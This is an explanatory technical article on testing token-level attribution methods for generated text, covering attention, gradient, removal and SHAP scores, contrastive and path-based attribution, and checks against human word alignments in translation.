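# Testing token-level explanations of generated text across translation, summarisation and other tasks

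## What a token-level explanation of generated text is

A token-level explanation of generated text is a set of numbers that estimate how strongly each token in a language model's input influenced its output. Tokens are the words and word fragments that the model processes, and each token's number is called its attribution score. Researchers use these scores, for example, to look for gender bias in translation systems or to detect translations with content that has no basis in the original.

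There are many ways to compute the scores. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, compared eight of them and noted that they can explain the same prediction differently. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines an attribution method as any function that takes a model, an input, a list of parts of that input and the resulting output, and returns one real number per part. Random numbers would satisfy this definition, so it does not help to choose between methods, and tests are needed to find out whether a given set of scores describes what the model did.

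### How the output comes about

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a decoding rule picks one (the most probable, say, or a random draw), and the chosen token joins the text that the model processes at the next step. So the model works from two things. One is the source, such as the sentence to translate or the document to summarise. The other is the prefix, the output tokens already in place. Multiplying the step-by-step probabilities gives the probability of the whole output:

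$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the source, $y$ is an output of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the prefix at step $t$. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) used this factorisation for neural translation, and it also holds for a chatbot's answer or a summary.

*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), which presents a software toolkit for attribution, gives an example in which a translation model turned "The teacher loses her job" into the Dutch "De leraar verliest zijn baan". The translation is wrong because "zijn" means "his". The five Dutch words had probabilities of 0.69, 0.28, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.29, each given the English sentence and the Dutch words before it. Multiplying these gives the whole sentence a probability of about 0.013, leaving out the end marker. Such products become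 tiny for long texts, so people usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which here gives about −4.36. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) takes this sum as the quantity to explain.

Explaining a text requires keeping it fixed. In teacher forcing, the evaluator does this by feeding the model a given output as its prefix, whatever the model would have chosen. The technique comes from training, where the decoder (the part of the model that writes) receives the correct previous token when predicting the next one. A model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text in a single parallel pass, a shortcut that *TPA* (2025) uses. Teacher forcing also lets an evaluator explain a text that the model never wrote, such as a human reference translation. Sarti and colleagues, whose toolkit supports this, warn about forced texts that differ a lot from the model's natural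 output.

### Why the explanation is a map

A sentiment classifier makes one decision about a review, so one list of scores explains it. The Dutch sentence took five decisions, and each has its own list. Set side by side, the lists form an attribution map, with input tokens on one side and generated tokens on the other. These are the scores that Sarti and colleagues obtained with a method called input × gradient, defined further down:

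| Input token | De | leraar | verliest | zijn | baan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The (source) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| teacher (source) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| loses (source) | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| her (source) | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| job (source) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| De (prefix) | | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| leraar (prefix) | | | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
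| verliest (prefix) | | | | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| zijn (prefix) | | | | | 0.26 |

Each column explains one Dutch word. The empty cells belong to words that did not yet exist when the model made that choice.

Adding up each source row would turn the map into a single list, with "her" first at 0.62, then "job" at 0.60, "loses" at 0.59 and "teacher" at 0.45. That list would be nearly useless for investigating the mistranslation, because it doesn't show that "teacher" has a high score for "leraar" (0.20) and almost none for the pronoun "zijn" (0.03).

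The prefix scores in the lower half of the table also matter. For the last word, "baan", they add up to 0.41, compared with 0.45 for the source scores. Many studies keep only the source scores. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that this ignores indirect influence, since a source word can shape an early output word that then shapes a later one. Their method sets negative scores to zero, rescales each column to sum to one, and passes influence back along every path to the source. In the Dutch example, this raises the share of "teacher" in explaining "zijn" from 0.07 (source scores alone) to 0.14, mostly through "leraar" and "verliest". The method assumes that influence adds up linearly along these paths, and Walker and Ewetz present it as an abstraction, not as a description of the network's internal computation.

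### The standard methods

Below, $f_t$ is the number being explained at step $t$, usually the probability of $y_t$, its logarithm, or the raw score (the logit) from which the model computes the probability. The embedding of input token $i$, written $e_i$, is the vector that represents the token where it enters the network.

Attention weights are the cheapest explanation because the model computes them anyway. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, the weight of token $i$ at step $t$ is

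$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $q_t$ is a "query" vector for the current position, $k_i$ a "key" vector for token $i$, and $d$ their length. The network then mixes the tokens' "value" vectors in these proportions, so the weight is token $i$'s share of the mix. Bahdanau and colleagues give a nice case from French. Translating "the man" as "l'homme" requires a look at "man" before choosing among "le", "la", "les" and "l'", and their model spread its attention over both English words. The weakness is that a share of the mix is not an effect on the output. A token can have a large weight and a value vector that contributes little, and later layers can undo the mixing.

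Saliency measures sensitivity instead: how fast does the explained number change if token $i$'s embedding moves a little?

$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert$$

Input × gradient multiplies that slope by the embedding itself, so that a feature counts only if the output is sensitive to it and the feature is present:

$$s_i = e_i \odot \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial e_i}$$

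The product has one entry per dimension of the embedding, and a further rule has to combine these entries into one score per word.

Slopes at a single point can mislead. Take a toy score that rises one-for-one with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and stays flat after that. If the feature has the value 2, the slope there is zero, and both gradient methods declare the feature irrelevant, although without it the score would be 0 instead of 1. Integrated gradients avoids the problem by averaging the slope along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ (often all zeros) to the real one:

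$$s_i = (e_i - e'_i) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_t\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial e_i}\, da$$

In the toy case the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the feature receives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change. DeepLIFT reaches the same goal without the integral. It compares every unit of the network on the real input with the same unit on a reference input, passes the differences backwards layer by layer, and distributes the total change over the inputs:

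$$\sum_i s_i = f_t(x) - f_t(x')$$

All the gradient methods estimate what would happen if the input changed. Prediction difference, also known as occlusion, changes it and looks:

$$s_i = p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the source without token $i$. If deleting "teacher" lowered the probability of "leraar" from 0.28 to 0.05, "teacher" would score 0.23. The changed input is called a perturbation. Tokens can also be masked or replaced, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes occlusion in terms of masking and replacement.

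Value zeroing is a more surgical removal. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, argue that deleting a token outright changes the keys and queries too, and so redistributes attention across the whole sentence. The comparison then no longer isolates the token's own content. They set only the token's value vector to zero, leave keys and queries intact, and measure how far the representation $h_t$ at the position of interest turns away from the original:

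$$s_i = 1 - \cos\big(h_t^{\neg i},\, h_t\big)$$

The result concerns the model's internal representation, one layer at a time, and may not match the change in the probability of the next word.

LIME and SHAP treat the model as a box to query many times. LIME deletes random subsets of tokens, records $f_t$ for each perturbed input $z$ (with $z_i = 1$ if token $i$ stays and 0 if it goes), and fits a linear model to the results:

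$$\min_{w,\,b} \sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f_t(z) - b - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ favours perturbations close to the original, and the fitted coefficient $w_i$ is the score of token $i$. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players, and averages the effect of adding token $i$ over all the sets $S$ of other tokens that might already be present among $n$:

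$$s_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[f_t(S \cup \{i\}) - f_t(S)\big]$$

An example with two tokens shows how SHAP differs from plain removal. Suppose the probability is 0.1 with neither token, 0.3 with token A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.9 with both. Prediction difference gives A a score of 0.7 and B a score of 0.6, which together exceed the total gain of 0.8. SHAP gives them 0.45 and 0.35, which add up to exactly 0.8. However, SHAP requires many subsets, 32 for a five-word sentence and more than a million for twenty words, so programs usually sample them. A hybrid method, GradientSHAP, instead averages gradients over noisy inputs and random baselines.

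### Access and cost

The methods an evaluator can use depend first on access to the model, then on how many model runs each method needs. Prediction difference, LIME and SHAP need only the probabilities of chosen output tokens. The rest need the model's internals, so they cannot be used on proprietary models behind a paid interface. The table below gives rough counts of model runs, where $n$ is the number of source tokens and $T$ the number of output tokens. The timings come from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026), which explained one-word sentiment labels for film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

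| Method | Access | Work for a whole map | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | internals | one forward pass | 0.31 |
| Saliency, input × gradient | gradients | $T$ backward passes | 0.63 |
| DeepLIFT | gradients and internals | a small multiple of $T$ passes | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | $T$ × number of steps (16 here) | 6.45 |
| Value zeroing | internals | each layer again for every token | 45.20 |
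| Prediction difference | probabilities | about $n + T$ forward passes | not timed |
| LIME, SHAP | probabilities | one forward pass per perturbed input | not timed |

These times are for a single output word. Longer outputs take more time, especially with gradient methods, which need a new backward pass for each generated token. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that the running time of its own method, which also uses second derivatives, grows roughly linearly with the number of explained tokens. Removal methods are less affected by the number of output tokens, since one teacher-forced pass returns the probabilities of all of them, but they still slow down as the text gets longer. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) notes that removing components of a model takes a full pass per removal, and that the attention work in a pass grows with the square of the text's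 length. The same applies to removing words, so with one removal per word, doubling the text's length multiplies the attention work by eight. This is manageable for a sentence but very slow for a long document.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what people consider the right reasons. The two often coincide, because a competent model tends to use the same words a competent person would. They differ most visibly when the model makes a mistake.

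In the "zijn" example, anyone who knows both languages would link the Dutch pronoun to "her", so a map with all its weight on "her" would look sensible. But "her" is feminine and "zijn" is masculine, so "her" cannot explain why the model chose the masculine form. Sarti and colleagues suspect that the model has a strong prior for masculine forms, visible both in the pronoun and in "leraar", the word for a male teacher. When they replaced "leraar" in the prefix with the gender-neutral "leerkracht", the probability of the correct pronoun, "haar", rose by 0.20. A map that credits "leraar" with part of the pronoun is therefore closer to what the model did, though a bilingual annotator would probably mark it down. This is one sentence from one fairly small model, but it shows that agreement with people cannot substitute for faithfulness.

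Mohebbi and colleagues test faithfulness and plausibility separately. Huang and Chan test only faithfulness and name the lack of a plausibility test as a limitation, partly because nobody has an objective way to decide whether a dense or a sparse map serves people better.

### Why generation is harder to test than classification

A classifier picks one label from a short list, while a generator can return a different text every time. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, point out that a new random seed can change the next token and with it the whole explanation, yet most attribution methods treat the output as given. They also doubt that every token is worth explaining. A function word such as "a" may have no particular cause in the source, so nearly any set of scores for it would pass a test without being informative.

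Generation tasks also have many acceptable outputs. For example, "leraar" and "leerkracht" both translate "teacher". When an evaluator perturbs the source and the model answers with a paraphrase, the words change but the meaning may not, so the test needs some measure of how different two texts are. A classifier's label simply changes or stays the same. Having many acceptable outputs also makes it hard to write an answer key for explanations. Annotators can often point to one or two decisive words, but as Amara and colleagues observe, that leaves open what the scores of all the other words should be.

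The prefix causes a problem specific to generation. Suppose an evaluator deletes "job" from the English sentence to test whether "baan" depended on it. Under teacher forcing, the model still sees the prefix "De leraar verliest zijn" ("the teacher loses his") and can guess "baan" from that. The probability of "baan" may therefore barely change, even if the model relied on "job" when it first wrote the word. Letting the model generate freely removes the original prefix, but the model can still draw on its general knowledge. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing important input had a bounded effect for every method it compared, and attributes this to the models' ability to write plausible text from memory.

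Deleting tokens can also leave a source text unlike anything in the model's training data. The output may then change because the input is garbled, not because the deleted tokens were a reason for the original output. The same problem occurs with classifiers.

No single test avoids all of these problems, and researchers have tried several kinds. Some tests compare the map with word links marked by people, or use cases where the right explanation is known in advance. Others remove the top-ranked words (comprehensiveness), keep only those words (sufficiency), or mask words in proportion to their scores. Researchers have also trained a second model on the explanation, checked whether the scores predict the effect of random removals, and measured whether the explanation helps people with a task.

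## Choosing the output, the score and the unit to be explained

Before testing, an evaluator must decide which part of the output to explain, which number represents it, how to turn raw scores into one score per word, and whether to count influence that passes through earlier output words. Different choices can produce different maps for the same model, text and attribution method, so a method may fail a test merely because of how the evaluator added up its scores.

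### Which output

The narrowest choice is to explain a single token. Someone who wants to know where the pronoun "zijn" came from needs only one column of the Dutch map, and including the other four would obscure the answer. Amara and colleagues suggest that end users help build test sentences in which earlier words strongly influence that token. This gives the test a strong influence to detect, but the results then hold only for the kind of token people picked.

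A span is suitable when the part of interest is longer than one token, such as a name or the last sentence of a calculation. Sarti and colleagues' toolkit, Inseq, accepts start and end positions for the span. Explaining only that span also saves time with gradient methods.

Some questions are about the whole generated text. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* compares the input words that influence a model's answer to a multiple-choice question with those that influence its explanation of that answer. The explanation can run to 400 tokens, so the comparison needs one list of input-word scores for the answer and one for the whole explanation.

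The text to be explained can be the model's own or one that the evaluator supplies. The model's own text is the natural choice for asking why the model wrote what it did. If the model samples its words at random, the evaluator has to save the sampled text and explain it. Amara and colleagues would like methods that explain the probabilities of all the likely next tokens instead of just the sampled one.

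Supplying a text, such as a human reference translation, makes comparisons easier because every method and model has the same words to explain. It also lets researchers examine words that the model did not generate. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", and Sarti and colleagues forced a translation model to render "O bir teknisyen" as "She is a technician" and then as "He is a technician". The masculine pronoun was more probable by 0.46, and the Turkish word for technician scored 0.18 lower for "He" than for "She". But a map for a forced text only explains why the model gave those words the probability it did. If that probability was one in ten thousand, the map explains words that the model would hardly ever generate.

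*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compared similar options in a classification task, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The explanations were for either the score of the model's top answer or the loss on the correct answer. Both concern the same answer unless the model is wrong, in which case explaining the top answer's score means explaining the mistake, while the loss still concerns the correct answer.

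### Which number

Probability and its logarithm weigh the same change differently. A fall from 0.28 to 0.05 and a fall from 0.90 to 0.67 are both 0.23 in probability, but 1.72 and 0.30 in log probability. For a single output token, the choice does not affect the ranking of the input words, because the logarithm preserves order. Ranking by gradient is also unaffected, because the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, which rescales the whole column. The ranking can change when an evaluator adds up several output tokens. Dividing by $p$ multiplies the column for "leraar", at 0.28, by 3.6 and the column for "De", at 0.69, by only 1.4, so unlikely words count for more in the total.

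For a whole text, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* explains the sum of the log-probabilities. *GBC* (2026), a method for optimising systems of several language models that work together, takes the gradient of the product of the probabilities instead. Calculus connects the two:

$$\nabla p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\; \nabla \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

So both rank the input tokens of one text identically, but the product shrinks every score by the probability of the text, which makes it a poor basis for comparing a short output with a long one.

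A token's logit doesn't show how the token compares with the other candidates. If deleting an input word lowers every candidate's logit by 2, the chosen token's logit falls by 2 but its probability doesn't change. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), a study of text classifiers, mentions a similar argument for starting from probabilities rather than logits, and adds that nobody seemed to have measured how much the choice matters.

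A model that returns only text does not provide these numbers, so the evaluator needs a scalarizer, a function that turns a change in the text into one number.

### One word instead of another

Even a probability mixes many reasons together. To continue "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", a model has to settle on a verb, on its "-ing" form and on something that dogs do. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, observed that ordinary explanations often give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That accounts for the "-ing", but it doesn't tell anyone why the model preferred "barking" to "crying". Their remedy is to explain a contrast between the chosen token, or target $y_t$, and an alternative, the foil $y_f$. In the removal version, with $q$ for the model's output score and $x$ for everything the model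 has read so far, the formula is

$$s_i = \big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\setminus i})\big] - \big[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\setminus i})\big]$$

A word gets a high importance score if removing it lowers the model's score for the target more than for the foil. For gradient methods, Yin and Neubig take the gradient of $q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)$.

Suppose "barking" has a probability of 0.20 and "crying" 0.08. Removing "from" divides both by twenty, to 0.01 and 0.004. Removing "dog" instead lowers "barking" to 0.04 and raises "crying" to 0.10. Plain removal therefore ranks "from" (0.19) above "dog" (0.16), while the contrast ranks "dog" (0.18) above "from" (about 0.11). With log-probabilities as $q$, the contrast is zero for "from", which raises both verbs' probabilities by the same factor, and 1.83 for "dog". Logits would give the same contrast as log-probabilities, because the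 two differ only by a term that is the same for every word in the vocabulary and cancels in the subtraction.

Yin and Neubig tested the idea on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). They used pairs of English sentences that differ in one word, where one sentence is correct and the other is not, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". A rule marks the word that determines which form is correct, here "teenagers". They scored each explanation method by taking one divided by the rank it gives this word and averaging over all sentences.

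| Scores | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Input × gradient, ordinary | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Input × gradient, contrastive | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Removal, ordinary | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Removal, contrastive | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The contrastive version did better than the non-contrastive one in every pair, but on GPT-Neo, contrastive input × gradient only matched random scores. In most cases, the gain was larger when the deciding word was further from the target. On sentences where GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical word a higher probability than the grammatical one, neither version was clearly better.

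They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, and collected 4,000 answers. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with input × gradient and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With removal, they were right 63.1% of the time, and with contrastive removal 64.6%. The advantage of the contrastive versions is statistically significant but small. The task also favours them, because the students had to choose between two words and only the contrastive explanations were about both.

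The explanation depends on the foil. The word "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", while "stop" favours "barking" over "walking", because people usually want barking to stop but don't mind walking. Yin and Neubig compared explanations across 10,000 foils and found that the foils fall into groups. For the target "he", for example, "she", "her" and "herself" were in the same group, so the exact choice among them probably matters little. In translation, an alternative translation is a natural foil, such as "haar" for "zijn". Attention weights are harder to adapt, because the model computes them before it scores any candidate word, so they are the same whichever foil the evaluator chooses.

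### From raw scores to words

People read whole words, but a model may read one word as several fragments. Amara and colleagues give the example of "Himalayas", which the model reads as "Himal" and "ayas". Suppose these fragments score 0.3 and 0.1, and a neighbouring unsplit word scores 0.25. Adding the fragment scores ranks "Himalayas" first with 0.4, while averaging them ranks it second with 0.2. Adding favours words that the tokenizer splits, and averaging tends to penalise them. Removal methods can avoid this choice by treating the fragments as one unit and removing them together, as Amara and colleagues propose for SHAP.

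Gradient methods also need a rule for reducing each token's vector to one number. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common ones: add up the entries, take the vector's length (the L2 norm) or take its dot product with the token's embedding. Here is a toy case with two dimensions:

| Word | Gradient | Embedding | Sum | Length | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
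| bank | (3, −2) | (0.2, 0.5) | 1 | 3.61 | −0.4 |
| river | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 1.41 | 1.5 |

The sum ranks "river" first because the 3 and the −2 of "bank" partly cancel. The length ranks "bank" first by a wide margin. The dot product also ranks "river" first, and it gives "bank" a negative score, meaning that the word counted against the output.

These numbers measure different things. The length is the fastest rate at which the output could change if the embedding moved slightly in any direction. The dot product estimates the effect of shrinking the embedding to zero, which roughly approximates removing the word. The plain sum is harder to defend because it corresponds to raising every entry of the embedding by the same amount, which has no particular meaning for a word.

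*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) works through these variants for a small model and warns that they can contradict each other. It also points out that norms are never negative, so they don't show whether a word helped or hurt. Yin and Neubig left gradient norms out of their user study for this reason. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) supports using the length, citing a finding from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that it was the most faithful way to expose shortcut words in BERT, a model often used for classification. That finding concerns single labels and planted shortcuts, and it may not carry over to long outputs. Sarti and colleagues also took lengths, so the Dutch map has no negative entries and cannot show whether "teacher" pushed the model towards "zijn" or away from it.

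The order of operations also matters when using gradient lengths. If two fragments of a word have the gradients (2, 0) and (−2, 0), adding the vectors first gives a length of zero, but adding their lengths gives 4. Contrasts have the same problem. If a word's gradient is (3, 0) for the target and (0, 3) for the foil, subtracting one finished map from the other gives 3 − 3 = 0, but the difference between the vectors has a length of 4.24. Inseq supports both calculations, and Sarti and colleagues subtracted finished maps for the Turkish pronouns.

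GBC further reduces the scores to a single weight for a whole message that one model passes to another. It considers both the mean and the maximum over tokens. If one decisive token among a hundred scores 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.01 and the maximum is 1.

Normalisation usually comes last. Rescaling each column to sum to one makes columns comparable, but it removes their overall size. Raw scores of 0.02 and 0.02 become 0.50 and 0.50, and scores of 2 and 1 become 0.67 and 0.33. An output token that hardly depends on the source then looks as well explained as any other. Negative scores need a separate rule. With scores of 3 and −2, setting negatives to zero gives shares of 1 and 0, while taking absolute values gives 0.6 and 0.4.

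Comparing two maps by the ranks of their scores can avoid some of this. For each question, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* sampled five explanations and compared their scores with those of the answer. On one question set, with LIME scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank correlation averaged 0.05 for the worst explanation and 0.32 for the best. Cosine similarity, which depends on the sizes of the scores, averaged 0.077 for the worst and 0.087 for the best. Ranks separated the explanations much more, but that doesn't prove they put them in the right order.

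### Influence through earlier output words

All the scores so far are direct: they connect an input token to an output token in one step. They can miss an input token's influence when a model writes out its reasoning. For example, MorehopQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, includes a passage about a film directed by Martha Coolidge. The question asks how many letters are between the first and last letters of the director's first name. The answer is 4, for "arth". If the model writes "Martha" before it writes "4", it can take the name from its own text and needs the passage very little to produce the "4".

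CAGE, the method of Walker and Ewetz, represents such a chain as an attribution graph. The nodes are all the prompt tokens and all the generated tokens. Edges run only from earlier tokens to later generated ones, so nothing leads into the prompt. Each edge has a weight of zero or more, and the weights of all edges into a generated token add up to one. To build the graph, the evaluator applies any attribution method at every step, with the prefix included, and records the raw score $T_{ij}$ of token $j$ for generated token $i$. The weights are then

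$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

and the total influence along paths of every length is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Here $A$ holds the direct influence, $A^2$ holds the influence through one intermediate token, and so on. The series is finite because the edges only run forward.

In the film example, suppose "4" depends on the written "Martha" with weight 0.9, and the written "Martha" depends on "Martha" in the passage with weight 0.8. The passage word has a direct weight of only 0.01 for "4", so it would barely show up on a direct map. Its indirect influence is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which brings its total to 0.73. The rest of the prompt has a direct weight of 0.09 and an indirect influence of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 through the written "Martha", for a total of 0.27. The two totals sum to one.

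This total assigns all influence to the prompt, so the graph cannot represent what the model learned in training. To explain a longer output, CAGE adds up the rows of $Y$ for that output's tokens. Each token contributes one full unit, so a comma counts as much as the final number.

The kind of influence to count depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Direct source scores are enough to match words between a sentence and its translation, and Sarti and colleagues mention this as a reason to leave the prefix out. Indirect influence matters when the evaluator wants to find out which facts in a prompt an answer depends on, and it matters more the longer the model reasons before answering. The two kinds of influence are the same for an output of one token.

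Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up direct prompt scores. They used five attribution methods and four models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They tested on MorehopQA and on Facts, a task they built in which the prompt contains nine Wikipedia claims and asks for a list of three. The evaluator supplies that list as the output. Their test overwrites prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and tracks how fast the probability of the original output falls. RISE and MAS summarise this fall, and lower values are better for both.

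On MorehopQA and Facts, CAGE won all 40 comparisons using the two 8-billion-parameter models, by 11% on average, and all 40 using the smaller models. When the scores came from overwriting sentences one at a time, CAGE improved RISE for the larger Qwen model on MorehopQA from 0.305 to 0.230. Some wins were very narrow. With a related method on Facts, the same model's RISE improved only from 0.185 to 0.184.

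The mathematics results come from word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, where the final answer is the part to explain. CAGE again did better in all 40 removal comparisons, this time across all four models and by 16% on average. Walker and Ewetz also measured attribution coverage, the fraction of the relevant sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the score. With four relevant sentences, that range is 0.125 to 0.375. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 coverage comparisons. But coverage rewards maps that spread their scores evenly, so a faithful map would score poorly if the model relied mostly on one sentence.

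The removal measures test only the totals for whole prompt sentences. Nobody removed or changed an intermediate sentence, so the paths and the edges between generated sentences remain untested. Two graphs that route the 0.72 through different intermediate steps would get the same result. A direct test of the path would edit the intermediate token. If someone replaces the written "Martha" with "Anna" and the model then answers 2, the path is probably real. Sarti and colleagues made this kind of edit when they replaced "leraar" with "leerkracht".

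In one of Walker and Ewetz's examples, which uses a Facts prompt, CAGE gave credit to a claim already listed in the output when explaining the next two claims. They take this as a sign that the model keeps track of what it has listed to avoid repetition. But the graph passes credit back to the earlier claim whenever the first listed sentence has any weight, so the pattern would appear with or without such tracking.

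They also tried CAGE without its restrictions on the weights. Unscaled weights can grow rapidly along a path (three steps of weight 3 multiply to 27), and two negative weights multiply to a positive one, so two negative influences in a row look like support. On 100 MorehopQA inputs with the larger Qwen model, dropping the rescaling worsened RISE from 0.186 to 0.212 for scores from sentence removal. For scores that combine attention with integrated gradients, RISE improved slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346. Walker and Ewetz conclude that relaxing the restrictions consistently hurts, which slightly overstates these results.

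### Choices hidden in default settings

In practice, software defaults determine many of these choices before the evaluator considers them. Sarti and colleagues introduce Inseq with a three-command example in which the user loads a Flan-T5 model with integrated gradients, enters the question "Does 3 + 3 equal 6?" and displays the map. The user doesn't specify a probability or a norm, but the map depends on the choice of both.

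| Choice | In the three-command example | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | every token of the model's own answer | supply a text, or set a start and end position |
| Score | the built-in target for the method | name another function, such as the difference in probability between target and foil |
| Unit | the default token-level aggregation | choose and chain other aggregators |
| Prefix | included, through `attribute_target=True` | set the switch to false |
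| Indirect influence | not counted | run a separate calculation, such as CAGE |

Sarti and colleagues recommend including the prefix (fourth row) in most cases, but their code for the Turkish pronouns omits the switch, so the resulting map has only source scores. A user who copied that code for the Dutch sentence would lose the lower half of the map, including the score of 0.13 that connects "zijn" to "leraar".

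## Checking translation explanations against human word alignments

Translation has an advantage over other generation tasks because bilingual people can mark which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. These markings are called word alignments. Statistical translation systems, which preceded neural ones, depended on alignments, and annotators marked a few hundred sentence pairs by hand in several languages. Researchers now also use these pairs to test attribution maps. They convert each map into word links and measure how much those links disagree with the annotators' links.

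### From a map to an error rate

The standard count is the alignment error rate (AER), which *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (2019) credits to Och and Ney (2000). It allows for doubt on the annotators' side. As *Adversarial Structured Prediction for Multivariate Measures* (2017) explains, a sure link is unambiguous, while a possible link may or may not hold. With $S$ for the sure links, $P$ for the possible links (sure ones included) and $A$ for the links proposed by the map,

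$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

The rate is 0 if the map yields every sure link and nothing outside $P$. It rises if the map misses a sure link or yields a link that no annotator considered possible. Missing a merely possible link is not penalised.

The usual rule links each target word to the source word with the highest score. In the Dutch map from the first section, this links "leraar" to "teacher", "verliest" to "loses", "zijn" to "her" and "baan" to "job", but it also links "De" to "her" (0.15) instead of "The" (0.10). Suppose annotators mark The–De, teacher–leraar, loses–verliest and job–baan as sure, and her–zijn as only possible because the genders differ. Then $A$ has 5 links and $S$ has 4. Three of the proposed links are sure, and four are possible when the sure ones are included, so the AER is 1 − 7/9 = 0.22. Most studies multiply by 100 and would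 report 22.

Annotators usually marked human translations, not the model's own, so the evaluator normally has to use teacher forcing.

### What the main experiments found

Attention did well in an early test. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) used 508 English–German sentence pairs and reported alignment error rates of 0.34 to 0.39 for its attention models, against 0.32 for the Berkeley Aligner, a program built for alignment. Those models were recurrent networks, and word alignments turned out to be much harder to read from the attention in transformers.

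Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with gradients in three kinds of translation model. Their score is the dot product of a word's gradient and its embedding, with the sign kept. They also tried SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the embeddings (30 times in their case) and averages the resulting scores. These are their AERs on human translations, with two alignment programs for comparison:

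| Model | Scores | German–English | French–English | Romanian–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | attention | 38.5 | 27.4 | 40.9 |
| | gradient | 33.1 | 22.7 | 37.1 |
| | smoothed gradient | 27.3 | 18.1 | 32.4 |
| Recurrent | attention | 42.8 | 38.0 | 47.1 |
| | gradient | 47.5 | 41.6 | 54.2 |
| | smoothed gradient | 31.4 | 25.0 | 40.4 |
| Transformer | attention | 53.4 | 48.7 | 51.6 |
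| | gradient | 77.7 | 72.5 | 74.6 |
| | smoothed gradient | 36.4 | 25.9 | 41.2 |
| None | fast-align | 28.4 | 15.9 | 33.8 |
| None | GIZA++ | 21.0 | 9.8 | 28.7 |

Smoothing makes a large difference for the transformer, whose unsmoothed gradient is far worse than attention. Ding and colleagues think that the transformer's output changes so unevenly around the real input that the slope at a single point is a poor guide. Smoothing alone does not explain the smoothed gradient's results, because smoothed attention did slightly worse than plain attention on German–English (55.8). The researchers chose the noise settings using the transformer on 30 of the German–English test sentences, so the transformer's score on that language pair is slightly inflated.

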